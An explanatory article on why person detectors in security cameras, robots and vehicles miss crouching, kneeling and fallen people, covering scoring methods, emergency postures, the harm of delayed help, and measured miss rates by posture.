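# Missed detections of crouching and fallen people by security cameras and robots

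## How a person detector works and what counts as a miss

A person detector is software that draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Security cameras use it to raise an alert when someone enters an area. Mobile robots and driverless tractors use it to stop before they hit someone. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which human annotators had drawn the boxes.

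Many of those photographs show people on their feet. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) introduced a benchmark filmed from a car in Los Angeles. The paper divided the image collections of the time into "person" collections, which show people in any pose, and "pedestrian" collections, which show upright people standing or walking. Dollár and colleagues focused on pedestrians, which they considered more relevant to surveillance, robotics and car safety. A worker crouching behind a machine or lying on a warehouse floor is not a pedestrian in this sense. The term "non-upright person" covers anyone who is crouching, kneeling, sitting on the ground, collapsing or lying down.

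### From image to alert

When a camera above a loading bay records a person crouching beside a pallet, the detector's network converts each frame into several coarse grids and proposes a candidate box with a score at each grid point. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector of this type. Its dense mode scores 8,400 candidates per image, while its default mode returns at most 300 boxes.

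The detector can already miss the crouching person at this stage if no candidate box fits them. Older detectors started from a fixed set of box shapes. *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) used a single shape, 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, to match the average pedestrian, and rejected unsuitable shapes as noisy and harmful to accuracy. *Illumination and Temperature-Aware Multispectral Networks for Edge-Computing-Enabled Pedestrian Detection* (2021) kept several shapes but dropped every one that was wider than tall to save computing time. A person lying across the view needs one of those wider boxes. If their box measures 170 by 50 pixels, the best-placed candidate of the 0.41 shape reaches an overlap score of only about 0.21 (the score runs from 0 to 1, and its formula follows below). The network may still detect the person, because it can stretch a candidate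 towards them. Many newer designs have no fixed set of shapes and predict the sides of the box directly from each grid point.

A common training method uses only the grid points that fall inside a person's true box as positive examples. Jocher and colleagues point out that a very small box may contain no grid points, in which case the network learns nothing from that object. The long, thin box of a distant person lying across the view can also fall between two rows of points. When YOLO26 selects training examples, it lengthens any box side shorter than the finest grid spacing, which should help with thin boxes as well as tiny ones.

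The software then discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold. Research code often sets this threshold close to zero. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01. An installed camera needs a higher threshold because most of the lowest-scoring boxes are false. *DETRPose* (2025) scored the same detectors at thresholds of 0.001 and 0.25. At the higher threshold, average precision, a pooled score that rewards both finding objects and ranking them above false boxes, fell from 50.0 to 45.5 for YOLOv8 and from 50.3 to 45.7 for YOLO11. Deleting false boxes from the bottom of a ranking cannot lower average precision, so the loss must come from correct boxes that the network produced but the threshold discarded for scoring under 0.25. The figures are not broken down by posture.

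A detector tends to draw several boxes around a clearly visible person, each shifted by a few pixels. Most detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, a rule that keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit. The limit matters when two people are close together. Suppose a casualty's box is 160 by 50 pixels, a first-aider kneels behind them in a box of 80 by 110, and the two boxes share an area of 80 by 50. Their overlap score is the shared area divided by the total area they cover, which is 4,000 / 12,800, or 0.31. Feifel and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, which would keep both boxes. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, a study of person detection from farm vehicles, set it at 0.3, which would delete the lower-scoring box. The default mode of YOLO26 does not need this rule because the network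 is trained to produce one box per person, but it must then learn to give two tangled bodies separate boxes.

Systems usually wait for several frames to confirm a detection before acting on it, because single frames produce too many false detections. Pezzementi and colleagues took 0.001 to 0.1 false detections per image as a reasonable range for an automated system with suitable filtering. Their camera recorded 7.5 images a second, so that range means between one false detection every two minutes and roughly one a second. Even the lower rate produces about 650 in a day of continuous running, which is more than any guard would tolerate.

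Confirmation delays an alert more for a poorly detected person than for a well detected one. If a rule requires three detections in a row, the average wait is 3.7 frames for someone the detector finds in 90% of frames. At 50%, it is 14 frames, or almost two seconds at the farm camera's speed. This calculation is optimistic because it treats frames as independent. Someone who lies still presents nearly the same image each time, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again. The resulting delay, called the time to first detection, can determine whether an alert comes early enough to help.

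Many systems confirm a detection by tracking, which links boxes from frame to frame into the path of one person. *ByteTraX* (2026) describes the usual weakness: the tracker uses only boxes that score above a threshold, which leaves out correct boxes with lower scores, and scores often change for reasons unrelated to whether the object is there. To recover some of these boxes, *ByteTrack* (2021) first links the high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match the low-scoring ones to the remaining tracks, because a low score sometimes marks a real object behind an obstacle. Its successor, *ByteTrackV2* (2023), explains that this method still treats a low-scoring box as background and deletes it if it matches no existing track. Someone who walks into view and then collapses may therefore keep their track, but a person who was already on the floor when a robot came round the corner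 has no earlier track and won't get one unless their score rises.

The remaining boxes go to a rule that determines whether the system acts. A camera might raise an alert only for a person inside a marked zone, and a robot might stop only for a person in its path. Even a confirmed box around a real person can fail to trigger a response, for instance if it is so badly placed that the person seems to be outside the zone.

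### Counting misses and false alarms

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the true boxes that annotators drew. Dollár and colleagues set out the rule that most later work follows. The comparison starts with the highest-scoring detection, and each detection and each true box can take part in at most one match. A true box without a match is a miss, and a detection without a match is a false alarm (except in ignore regions, where the benchmark counts neither). With those counts:

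recall = people found / (people found + people missed)

miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed) = 1 − recall

false alarms per image = unmatched detections / number of images

A detector with a lower confidence threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at which it was measured. Dollár and colleagues plotted miss rate against false alarms over the whole range of thresholds, and many benchmarks condense that curve into a single figure, the log-average miss rate.

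Whether two boxes match depends on the overlap score, also known as intersection over union or IoU:

overlap score = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The customary limit is 0.5, which Dollár and colleagues themselves called "arbitrary but reasonable".

In the crouching example, the person's true box is 80 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 8,000 pixels. The detector boxes only the head and shoulders, the top 45 rows, which cover 80 × 45 = 3,600 pixels. This box lies wholly inside the true one, so the combined area is 8,000 pixels and the overlap score is 3,600 / 8,000 = 0.45. At an overlap limit of 0.5, the person counts as missed, and the detected box also counts as a false alarm because it matches no true box. At a limit of 0.3, the same output is a correct detection. The operator gets an alert in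 both cases if the detector's confidence score clears the threshold and the box persists.

Pezzementi and colleagues argued on similar grounds that a limit of 0.5 is "overly strict for a number of robotic applications" and too lenient for others. They suggested 0.3 for noticing or counting people and 0.7 for a machine that has to interact with them, and they ranked detectors on an average over limits of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The crouching person would count as found at only the two lowest limits. The looser limit may not suit every safety function, because a robot that judges distance from the bottom edge of a box would place this person farther away than they are and might brake late.

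How annotators mark a person can also change whether a detection counts as a miss. If the pallet hid the lower 55 rows of the same person, the overlap score would still be 0.45 under the method of Dollár and colleagues, who asked annotators to estimate the full body, including hidden parts, and scored detectors against that estimate. Pezzementi and colleagues marked only the visible part, so the same detector output would get a perfect score of 1.

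Badly placed boxes contribute a good deal to published error rates, at least among older systems. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) recalculated scores as if one type of error did not exist, and found that for most of the leading detectors of the time, placement errors hurt the result as much as confusing people with background. Feifel and colleagues later proposed separating placement errors from "ghost detections", which are false boxes with no person nearby. The box on the crouching person's head and shoulders would be a "localization error" in their scheme, since it overlaps a real person by at least 0.25 but its centre is too far from the true one. They regard ghosts as far more disruptive to an automated vehicle. Their categories would also make it easier to distinguish, within a posture's miss rate, people the detector overlooked from people it boxed badly.

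### A vocabulary for posture

Studies define terms such as "unusual pose" quite differently. Pezzementi and colleagues, for example, counted crouching as a typical pose. Their unusual poses included people on ladders, as well as mannequins that fell or lay on the ground. The terms below distinguish between these postures.

| Posture | Position of the body |
|---|---|
| Standing | Upright on the feet, including walking |
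| Crouching | On the feet, with hips and knees bent and the body low |
| Kneeling or seated | Weight on the knees or on the ground, with the trunk raised |
| Partly collapsed | Slumped or propped up, between a stable posture and lying |
| Prone | Lying face down |
| Supine | Lying face up |
| On the side | Lying on the left or right side, stretched out or curled up |
| Falling | Moving from any of the higher postures towards the ground |

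Terms such as "prone" describe the position a camera can see, not the reason for it. A prone person may be unconscious or repairing a conveyor. The direction in which someone is lying also affects the shape of the box around them. Someone lying across the view fills a wide, low box, while someone lying with their feet towards a high-mounted camera can fill a box with nearly the proportions of a standing person.

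### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The person detection described so far outputs a box around each person. Pose estimation also locates body points such as shoulders, hips and knees. In YOLO26, it is a separate output stage built on the same network. Pose software does not necessarily detect when someone is in trouble. Solbach and Tsotsos (2017), in *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly*, noted that none of the pose estimators they reviewed detected a fallen person, so they built a system that does. It uses a stereo camera to locate the body points in three dimensions, estimates the position of the floor, and uses both to decide whether the person has fallen. It does this only if the average confidence over the detected body points exceeds 60%. If the estimator has low confidence in a casualty's visible limbs, the average can miss that threshold, and the system then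 does not assess whether the person has fallen.

Fall detection means recognising the fall itself, a movement that takes a second or two. Fallen-person detection means finding someone who is already on the ground. A system built to detect falls can miss a person for hours if the fall happened out of view or before the camera was switched on. Solbach and Tsotsos made this distinction when reviewing earlier work, and *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance on the two tasks can differ. Schneider and colleagues labelled videos frame by frame, with separate classes for the fall, the fallen state, and simply lying down. A video model trained on CMDFall, a set of falls staged by 50 people, recognised 91% of falls and 92% of fallen states in unseen recordings from that set. On videos of genuine accidents, it recognised 51% of falls and only 10% of fallen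 states. Schneider and colleagues explain that actors in staged recordings get up at once, so the footage shows little of the long stillness that follows a real accident. A model trained on another staged set, Le2i, recognised 57% of falls and 51% of fallen states in the accident videos, but it also labelled 13% of everything else as fallen.

These figures come from software that labels the action in a video clip, so they are not miss rates for a person detector. Labeling actions is harder than detecting people in one respect, because a fallen person and a resting one may hold the same posture. Schneider and colleagues found that general-purpose multimodal models without special training for the task kept confusing the two. A care home alarm has to tell them apart, but a robot doesn't need to because it must stop for both.

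## Why the gap matters more in an emergency

On an ordinary day, a detector that misses many crouching or lying people may still find nearly everyone, because nearly everyone is upright. The gap matters more in an emergency only if three things are true: more people are crouching or lying down, the detector misses people in those postures more often, and people or machines are relying on it at the time. If nobody acts on a camera's output, for example, a missed person is no worse off than they would be without the camera.

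### What people do and suffer in emergencies

In some emergencies, people get low on purpose. The usual fire-safety advice is to crawl under smoke, because the air near the floor tends to be cooler and clearer. For earthquakes, New Zealand's advice is to "drop, cover and hold". An emergency sheet titled *Earthquake* describes this as getting down on hands and knees, sheltering under a sturdy table if one is within a few steps, and holding on until the shaking stops. Someone sheltering under a table is both low and partly hidden.

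In other emergencies people have no choice about being on the ground. Toxic gas or an electric shock can leave a worker unconscious on the floor, and a falling load can pin someone down. *Concept of the term long lie* (Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of people stuck on the ground until help came. Besides falls, the causes included loss of consciousness, infection, intoxication and serious injury.

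A first impact can also put someone on the ground in front of moving wheels. *Case analysis and finite element analysis of adult head skull fractures* covers 41 people run over by vehicles. Fifteen were motorcyclists or cyclists run over after a collision. In another 11 cases, a medium or heavy vehicle turning right knocked someone down and then drove over them at less than 10 km/h. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the street after an impact had knocked her down.

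These cases show how people end up on the ground, but not how often. The best objection to the premise is that most people stay on their feet, and earthquake research gives it some support. *Behavioral Response in the Immediate Aftermath of Shaking* cites a survey about the 2011 Christchurch and Tohoku earthquakes in which 34% of people froze, 20% evacuated at once and only 12% ducked, covered and held on. After a 2012 earthquake in northern Italy, 42% reported moving to another room and 2% sheltering under a table. In the indoor earthquake footage used in *Developing a database for pedestrians' earthquake emergency evacuation in indoor scenarios*, evacuation was the first protective behaviour in 49% of cases. Security cameras at Christchurch's public hospital recorded 213 people during the 2011 earthquake, and none carried out all three recommended actions.

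Official advice is therefore a poor guide to what a camera will record. But that objection is based on everyone in the building, and a detector can only be right or wrong about the people still in view. Vinnell, Inch and colleagues (2026), in *Social influences on behavioural response to earthquake shaking*, studied security footage of Wellington airport during the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake. About half of the 19 people in one waiting area moved out of view and the other half dropped or took cover to some degree, so the people still on camera were the ones low to the ground.

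Nineteen people in one room are too few to give a general rate, and a camera above the exit would have recorded mostly upright people. The share of people who are not upright depends on the type of emergency and where the camera points. It rises most when someone collapses alone, because the only person in view is then on the ground.

### How the mix of postures changes a miss rate

The premise that detectors have this gap may not hold for all of them. A detector trained on many images of fallen people might find them as reliably as it finds pedestrians. A gap in a particular test might also come from darkness or distance instead of posture. Only measured miss rates can settle this for a given detector, but simple arithmetic shows how much a gap of a given size would matter.

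The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a detector misses 2% of upright people and 30% of non-upright people. If *p* is the share of people in view who are non-upright, then:

pooled miss rate = (1 − *p*) × 2% + *p* × 30%

With miss rates of 2% for upright people and 30% for non-upright people, the pooled miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28% when 1% of people are non-upright. If an emergency raises the non-upright share to 60%, the pooled rate rises to 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8%, even though the software and its two miss rates are unchanged.

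The table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse detector, both of which still miss 2% of upright people.

| Share of people who are non-upright | Pooled miss rate if the detector misses 4% of them | If it misses 30% | If it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.02% | 2.28% | 2.58% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three detectors score almost the same on the everyday mix, so a buyer comparing their pooled scores would have little reason to prefer one. On the emergency mix, the worst detector misses more than eleven times as many people as the best.

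Reviewing the errors may not reveal the problem either. If 1% of 10,000 people are non-upright, the detector in the middle column misses 198 upright people and 30 non-upright ones. A developer who set out to fix the most common type of miss would therefore work on detecting upright people. If 60% are non-upright, the same detector misses 80 upright people and 1,800 non-upright ones.

The calculation assumes that the emergency changes only people's posture. Smoke, dust or a power cut would probably raise both miss rates, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because the detector may find a person in a later frame, especially if they are crawling towards a door rather than lying still.

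### People lying on the road in Japan

A rare posture can also deserve more weight because people in it face greater danger. The clearest figures come from Japan, where the national traffic accident database has recorded since 2012 whether a pedestrian was lying on the road. From 2012 to 2016, people lying on the road made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties (1,827 of 286,383) but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths (602 of 7,256). About a third of the casualties who were lying on the road died, compared with roughly 2% of other pedestrian casualties.

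*Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* (Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues, 2021) extended the period to 2018 and found 2,452 such collisions, which killed 797 people. More than 80% of the collisions happened at night. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were about eight times as high at 30–40 km/h as in the slowest collisions, and almost 19 times as high above 50 km/h. A vehicle that detects the person too late to stop might therefore still save their life by slowing down. Koh and colleagues call for vehicles that recognise people on the road early and brake immediately.

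With the illustrative miss rates of 2% and 30%, the pooled miss rate would be about 2.2% on a test set that matched the postures of Japan's pedestrian casualties, and 4.3% on one that matched the postures of those killed. Neither figure is a prediction for real vehicles. Choosing between the test sets means deciding whether to count people equally or give more weight to those who stand to lose more.

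The collisions in the police data involved human drivers, and darkness may have mattered as much as posture, so the data do not show that a detector would have missed these people. It is also unclear how often an emergency had put someone on the road. Koh and colleagues mention earlier collisions, sudden illness and intoxication as known reasons, but had too little information about the victims to count them. Testing detectors in daylight on people lying down would leave out the conditions in which most of these collisions happened.

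### Whether anyone relies on the detector

One view is that cameras only supplement human reports. If a passenger collapses on a busy station platform, other passengers will probably call for help before any software raises an alert.

That answer works less well for people who are alone. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. It recorded 265 falls, 82% of which happened when the person was alone. In 143 falls, the person was alone and unable to get up. Help arrived within five minutes in only 17% of these, and in 28% the person lay on the floor for an hour or more. Everyone known to have lain there that long had fallen with nobody watching.

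Many participants had a pendant alarm or call bell, but in most of the falls that led to a long time on the floor, nobody used one. The reasons Fleming and Brayne heard were practical difficulties, worries about losing independence and a feeling that the alarm was not meant for such situations. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long stay on the floor about eightfold. Even in sheltered housing, where a warden lives in or visits, at least 27% of falls left someone on the floor for an hour or more, compared with 8% in care homes and hospitals.

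These were very old people, most of them frail, so the rates do not apply to a workplace, though the difficulty of calling for help does to some extent. A warehouse worker who collapses on a night shift may have a phone in their pocket and be unable to use it.

Operators also rely more on automatic detection as cameras outnumber the people who can watch them. *VFP290K* (An, Kim and colleagues), which presents a collection of images for training software to find fallen people, cites a forecast of more than a billion security cameras worldwide and argues for automatic detection because searching the recordings by hand takes so long. An operator responsible for hundreds of cameras may look at a particular one only when an alert appears. What the operator sees then depends on the detector, even if the operator makes every decision about sending help.

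### How much harm a delay does

A late alert matters only if finding the person sooner would have helped them. The physical complications of a "long lie", the medical term for being stuck on the ground for a long time, are well documented. Kubitza and colleagues list hypothermia, dehydration, infection and the breakdown of muscle tissue. They found such complications in almost all patients in two studies, where the average time on the ground was 19 hours in one and almost two days in the other. There is no agreed minimum time for a long lie. The definitions they found started at anything from five minutes to more than an hour.

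Evidence that delayed help causes deaths is harder to interpret. *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996) followed 367 people whom San Francisco paramedics found over 12 weeks. Mortality was 67% among those helpless for an estimated 72 hours or more and 12% among those helpless for less than an hour. Some of that difference must come from how ill people were to begin with, because the sickest people are the least able to call for help. The totals also include people who were already dead when the paramedics arrived.

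*The characteristics and risk factors of fatal falls among adults* analyzed 22,798 deaths from falls in Yunnan, China. People survived for a significantly shorter time in the 625 cases where nobody found them promptly. This analysis has a similar problem, because everyone in the data died. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the 625 would have survived if someone had found them sooner.

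Fleming and Brayne found that people who had spent an hour or more on the floor had about four times the odds of a serious injury or a fall-related hospital admission. They point out that an injury can keep someone on the floor as well as result from being there.

The main evidence against a mortality effect is *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers*, in which Cannon, Shaw and colleagues studied 503 people aged 65 and over. Of the 178 who were still on the floor when the ambulance crew arrived, 14 died within 90 days. Those 14 had averaged 59 minutes on the floor, while the survivors had averaged 98. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cannon and colleagues concluded that long waits were not causing deaths in this group. With only 14 deaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly for cameras, someone had called an ambulance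 for every patient in the sample, so the study cannot measure the danger of lying where nobody knows to call one.

A British project described in *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026) may give a better answer. Its protocol calls the existing evidence "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality inconclusive. The researchers plan to analyse about 115,000 ambulance calls, including an estimated 16,000 long lies, partly to find out how long a person can lie on the ground before it becomes harmful.

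The evidence so far supports a real benefit from finding someone hours sooner, but the benefit of saving a few minutes after a simple fall is uncertain. However, someone in cardiac arrest or in a room filling with smoke may have only minutes, and a person in front of a moving machine has seconds.

### What a miss does in each use

If a security camera meant to raise alerts misses a crouching or fallen person, the operator receives no alert. The screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong, so the operator has no reason to check again. The person waits until someone walks past or the detector finds them in a later frame.

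A miss does more harm when software uses the detector to count people in a room. If the software counts a room as empty when a casualty is on the floor, rescuers may search other rooms first, or a control system may restart machinery. In these cases, the camera's count has replaced a human check rather than supplementing it.

Another illustrative calculation shows how far trust in a pooled score can mislead. Suppose that after an accident one room in five contains a single casualty, who is lying down, and that the software never reports a person in an empty room. If it misses 2.28% of people, the pooled figure from the everyday mix, the chance that a room it calls empty contains a casualty is:

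(0.2 × 0.0228) / (0.2 × 0.0228 + 0.8) = 0.6%

At the 30% miss rate for non-upright people, the chance of leaving someone behind is 0.06 / 0.86, or 7%. A rescue leader who relied on the pooled figure would underestimate this risk by a factor of about twelve.

If a mobile robot's detector misses a person, the robot may not stop. Many robots also use presence sensing, which registers that something occupies a space without deciding whether it is a person. A laser scanner of this kind can still stop the robot, provided its beam is low enough to hit a person lying flat. If the robot depends on the camera, the detector has to find the person while the robot still has enough distance to brake.

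In a search, a drone or robot may pass over each place only once. If the detector misses a casualty on that pass, the searchers mark the area as covered and move on. The person may then be harder to find than if the search had not reached them yet, because the searchers have a reason to look elsewhere.

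## Measured miss rates by posture

Few studies have measured how well detectors find people in different postures, but most of those suggest that detectors do worse on people who are lying, falling, kneeling or bent over. The difference ranges from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points, partly because the studies used different scores, postures and comparison groups.

### From box shapes to staged falls

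In an early breakdown of missed detections, *An Exploration of Why and When Pedestrian Detection Fails* (Rajaram, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi, 2015) used the shape of a person's bounding box as a rough stand-in for posture. The study ran a single detector on two collections of driving images and assigned each missed pedestrian one likely cause. It attributed a miss to box shape if the height of the ground-truth box was less than two or more than three times its width. A missed person crouching in a box 80 pixels wide and 100 pixels high would fall into this group, but so might a pedestrian taking a long stride.

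At one false alarm per ten images, Rajaram and colleagues attributed most misses to occlusion and small size. Posture may still have contributed, because they considered box shape only after truncation by the image edge, occlusion and a height below 50 pixels. Crouching makes a person's box shorter, so some crouching people would have counted as small instead of oddly shaped.

Pezzementi and colleagues chose the postures for their 2017 benchmark before they filmed it. The benchmark, from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 76,662 labelled images of people in a Florida orange grove and a Pennsylvania apple orchard. Eleven people took turns standing, crouching and walking in front of a tractor or pickup truck with a camera on its roof. The team used a mannequin for the falls because a real fall in front of a moving vehicle would have been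 dangerous. In other videos, the mannequin was already lying in the row, either along or across it.

The benchmark's main score, the average detection rate, covers the five overlap limits from 0.3 to 0.7. At each limit, the team read off a detector's miss rate at nine false-alarm rates between 0.001 and 0.1 per image, which gave 45 miss rates:

average detection rate = 100% − average of the 45 miss rates

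The average detection rate is taken over several overlap limits, so a rate of 14% doesn't mean that the detector would find 14% of people in practice. Suppose one detector finds 80% of people at the two loosest limits and 30% at the three strictest. Its average is (2 × 80 + 3 × 30) / 5 = 50%, the same as that of a detector that finds half the people at every limit. For a simple alert, which needs only a roughly placed box, the first detector would be much more useful.

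The table gives results for typical and unusual poses. RPN+BF and MS-CNN were leading detectors on city driving benchmarks at the time, and DetectNet was a widely used general detector. The team designed Multiscale Foveal Context, which takes in a large area around each person.

| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF | 48.8% | 14.0% | 34.8 |
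| MS-CNN | 59.5% | 19.1% | 40.4 |
| DetectNet | 10.2% | 0.7% | 9.5 |
| Multiscale Foveal Context | 62.7% | 41.1% | 21.6 |

All four detectors did worse on unusual poses, even though their training images included such poses. DetectNet had the smallest gap only because it found so few people in any pose, so a buyer needs to see the score for each posture as well as the gap between them. The team's own detector scored almost three times as high as RPN+BF on unusual poses, so the size of the gap depends on the detector.

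The unusual group does not match "non-upright" well, since it includes people on ladders but not crouching people. Because of the ladder images, the group's score could be much higher than the score for people on the ground alone. For example, if ladder images made up a quarter of the group and RPN+BF found people on ladders as well as it found typical ones, its score for the falling and lying mannequins would be (14.0 − 0.25 × 48.8) / 0.75, or 2.4%. If people on ladders were instead harder to find than fallen ones, the score for the mannequins would be above 14.0%. Crouching people may also have lowered the typical group's score, which would make the gap between the two groups look smaller.

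Other conditions changed along with posture. The lying mannequins were in the middle of the row, where grass and weeds covered part of them, especially in the orange grove. The falling ones started at the edge of the trees, where varying amounts of foliage stood in front of them. These detectors had trouble with fallen figures in orchards, but the results don't show how much of the trouble came from posture alone.

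### The same scenes with standing and kneeling workers

Computer-generated scenes let researchers change a person's posture while keeping the place, camera and lighting the same. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) did this in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* at Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews on solar-construction sites. They focused on what they call low poses: kneeling, squatting and bending deeply at the waist. Someone bent over with straight legs is not crouching, but their bounding box is also lower and wider than a standing person's.

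The team rendered 200 construction scenes in five versions. The first used one set of human figures, and the second used four new figures standing upright. The third put the new figures into poses taken from real site images, and the last two changed the size of the figures. The comparison covers 968 people who appear in all five versions.

The detector was YOLO11s, a small general-purpose model. The team trained it further on 200 public construction images and used another 50 to choose a confidence threshold of 0.45. A detection counted if its box had an overlap score of at least 0.5. The table shows how recall changed, with 95% intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling whole scenes.

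| Change between versions | People | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures to new standing figures | 968 | about +17 | +13.6 to +20.6 |
| Standing to low poses | 968 | about −17 | −20.3 to −14.4 |
| Standing to low poses, people in clear view | 130 | −29.2 | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| The same, with standing figures shrunk to match | 130 | −17.7 | −25.6 to −10.2 |
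| The same, with low-pose figures enlarged to match | 130 | −24.6 | −33.3 to −16.4 |

The detector missed 45.4% of the new standing figures and roughly 63% of the same figures in low poses. The figures' locations and the lighting were the same in both cases.

Those absolute rates probably don't apply to real sites. The detector found 87.5% of people in the 50 real images used to set the threshold, but it missed almost half of the rendered people standing upright. Swapping one set of human figures for another changed recall as much as kneeling or bending did, so Agarwal and colleagues compared postures only between versions that used the same figures.

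#### How much of the gap comes from height

A kneeling person is fewer pixels tall than the same person standing. Small figures are hard to detect in any posture, so the 17-point drop could be due to size alone. To check this, the team selected 130 people in 79 scenes whose bounding boxes overlapped little with anyone else's and were at least 4 pixels from the image edge. They compared low-pose figures with standing figures of the same box height, first by shrinking the standing figures and then by enlarging the low-pose ones.

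In this group, the gap was 29 points before resizing, about 18 with the standing figures shrunk, and 25 with the low-pose figures enlarged. Taken at face value, these results suggest that height explains between 5 and 12 of the 29 points. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the share is uncertain, but neither matched comparison is compatible with a gap of zero.

Low-pose figures take up more area than standing figures of the same height. In two real examples from the paper, the ratio of box width to height is 0.60 for a kneeling worker and 0.37 for a standing one, so at equal height the kneeling worker's box covers about 60% more of the image. The detector still missed more of the low-pose figures, so a lack of pixels is unlikely to be the main reason.

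However, kneeling changes a person's outline as well as their height, and a pile of materials that would hide a standing person's shins may hide most of a kneeling one. Resizing a figure also changes how much people hide each other. Enlarging and shrinking have opposite effects on this, so Agarwal and colleagues tried both, and the gap remained each time. They warn that the 130 people may not represent crowded scenes, since the selection favoured people who were apart from others.

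#### A second detector

The team also tested OWLv2, which detects whatever a text prompt describes, using the prompts "person" and "worker". Over all 968 people, its recall was 14.7 points lower for low poses, and 10.0 points lower after matching for height. Among the 130 people in clear view, the intervals for OWLv2 included zero, so this more controlled comparison doesn't establish a gap, though with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate one.

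The result for YOLO11s held up better when the team changed the image resolution. On the full-size renders, the gap with shrunken standing figures was 23.8 points (interval 15.5 to 32.5). That is somewhat larger than the original 17.7, but the two intervals overlap substantially.

The experiment gives good evidence that posture reduces recall for at least one detector. It combines kneeling, squatting and bending into a single result, and includes nobody lying down. The detector was also trained on only 200 images, so one trained on more construction workers might show a smaller difference in recall between postures, or none.

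### Sitting and lying people in real recordings

For *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) recorded real people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. Their equipment, meant for rescue robots, combined a colour camera, a thermal camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to many points around it. The detectors they tested draw a three-dimensional box around each person so a robot can locate them.

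They scored ten detectors by average precision. The table shows six of them on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Sensors | All people | Walking | Standing | Sitting | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Lidar | 32.6 | 41.2 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.1 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 53.4 | 62.5 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 23.8 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and colour | 60.5 | 62.6 | 32.3 | 45.0 | 22.3 |
| Thermal PointPainting | Lidar and thermal | 52.2 | 62.3 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 2.9 |
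| Tri-BEVFusion | All three | 60.7 | 71.0 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| PaintFusion | All three | 65.4 | 68.0 | 22.6 | 49.7 | 18.4 |

All ten detectors scored highest on walking people, and eight scored lowest on people lying down. The other two, SECOND and CenterPoint, scored slightly better on people lying down than on standing people. No detector scored above 24 on people lying down. Scores for sitting people fell in between, higher than those for standing people with six detectors and lower with four.

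These results show how a pooled score can mislead. PaintFusion, the team's own design, scores highest over all people, but CenterPoint scores higher on people who are lying down. A rescue team that chose by the pooled score would get PaintFusion, even though CenterPoint was better at finding casualties on the ground, at least by this measure. Every detector's pooled score is closer to its score for walking people than to its score for any other posture, which suggests that walking people strongly influenced the pooled score.

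A detector can score low on lying people even when it finds them. Kramer and colleagues required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 0.5 in three dimensions, which is harder to achieve for a flat box. Suppose a lying person's true box is 30 centimetres high and the detector's box is perfect except that it sits 10 centimetres too high. The boxes share 20 centimetres of height and together span 40, so the overlap score is 0.5, which just meets the threshold. The same error for a standing person 170 centimetres tall gives 160 / 180, or 0.89. If the error were slightly larger, the lying person would count as missed, even though the box would still lead a rescuer straight to them.

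The test was easier than a real search in some respects. Kramer and colleagues divided each recording into short pieces, with one-second gaps between them, and used some for training and others for testing. The detectors may therefore have trained on images of the same rooms, and perhaps the same people, as in the test. The researchers also excluded anyone closer than 5 metres or farther than 30, and people with almost no lidar points on them, but they included people partly buried in debris, an important case in rescue work.

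Scores for people lying down fell to near zero for every detector the team checked when the training data included no one in that posture. The scores in the table show the better case, in which the training data did include people lying down.

### A test with almost no gap for larger models

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) provides some evidence that ordinary camera detectors can cope with unusual postures. The paper is about a camera that recognises clothing by the light it reflects, and compares it with detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Ono tested the detectors on 1,200 images of ordinary scenes, mostly with standing people, and on 300 images of himself in rapid motion and extreme postures.

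YOLOv5x, the largest of the five YOLOv5 models, had an average precision of 97.8 on the ordinary scenes and 97.6 on the extreme postures. YOLOv5s, which is much smaller, also lost less than one point. The smallest version, YOLOv5n, fell from 86.4 to 76.2, and MobileNet-V1, an older detector for low-powered devices, fell from 68.8 to 45.9.

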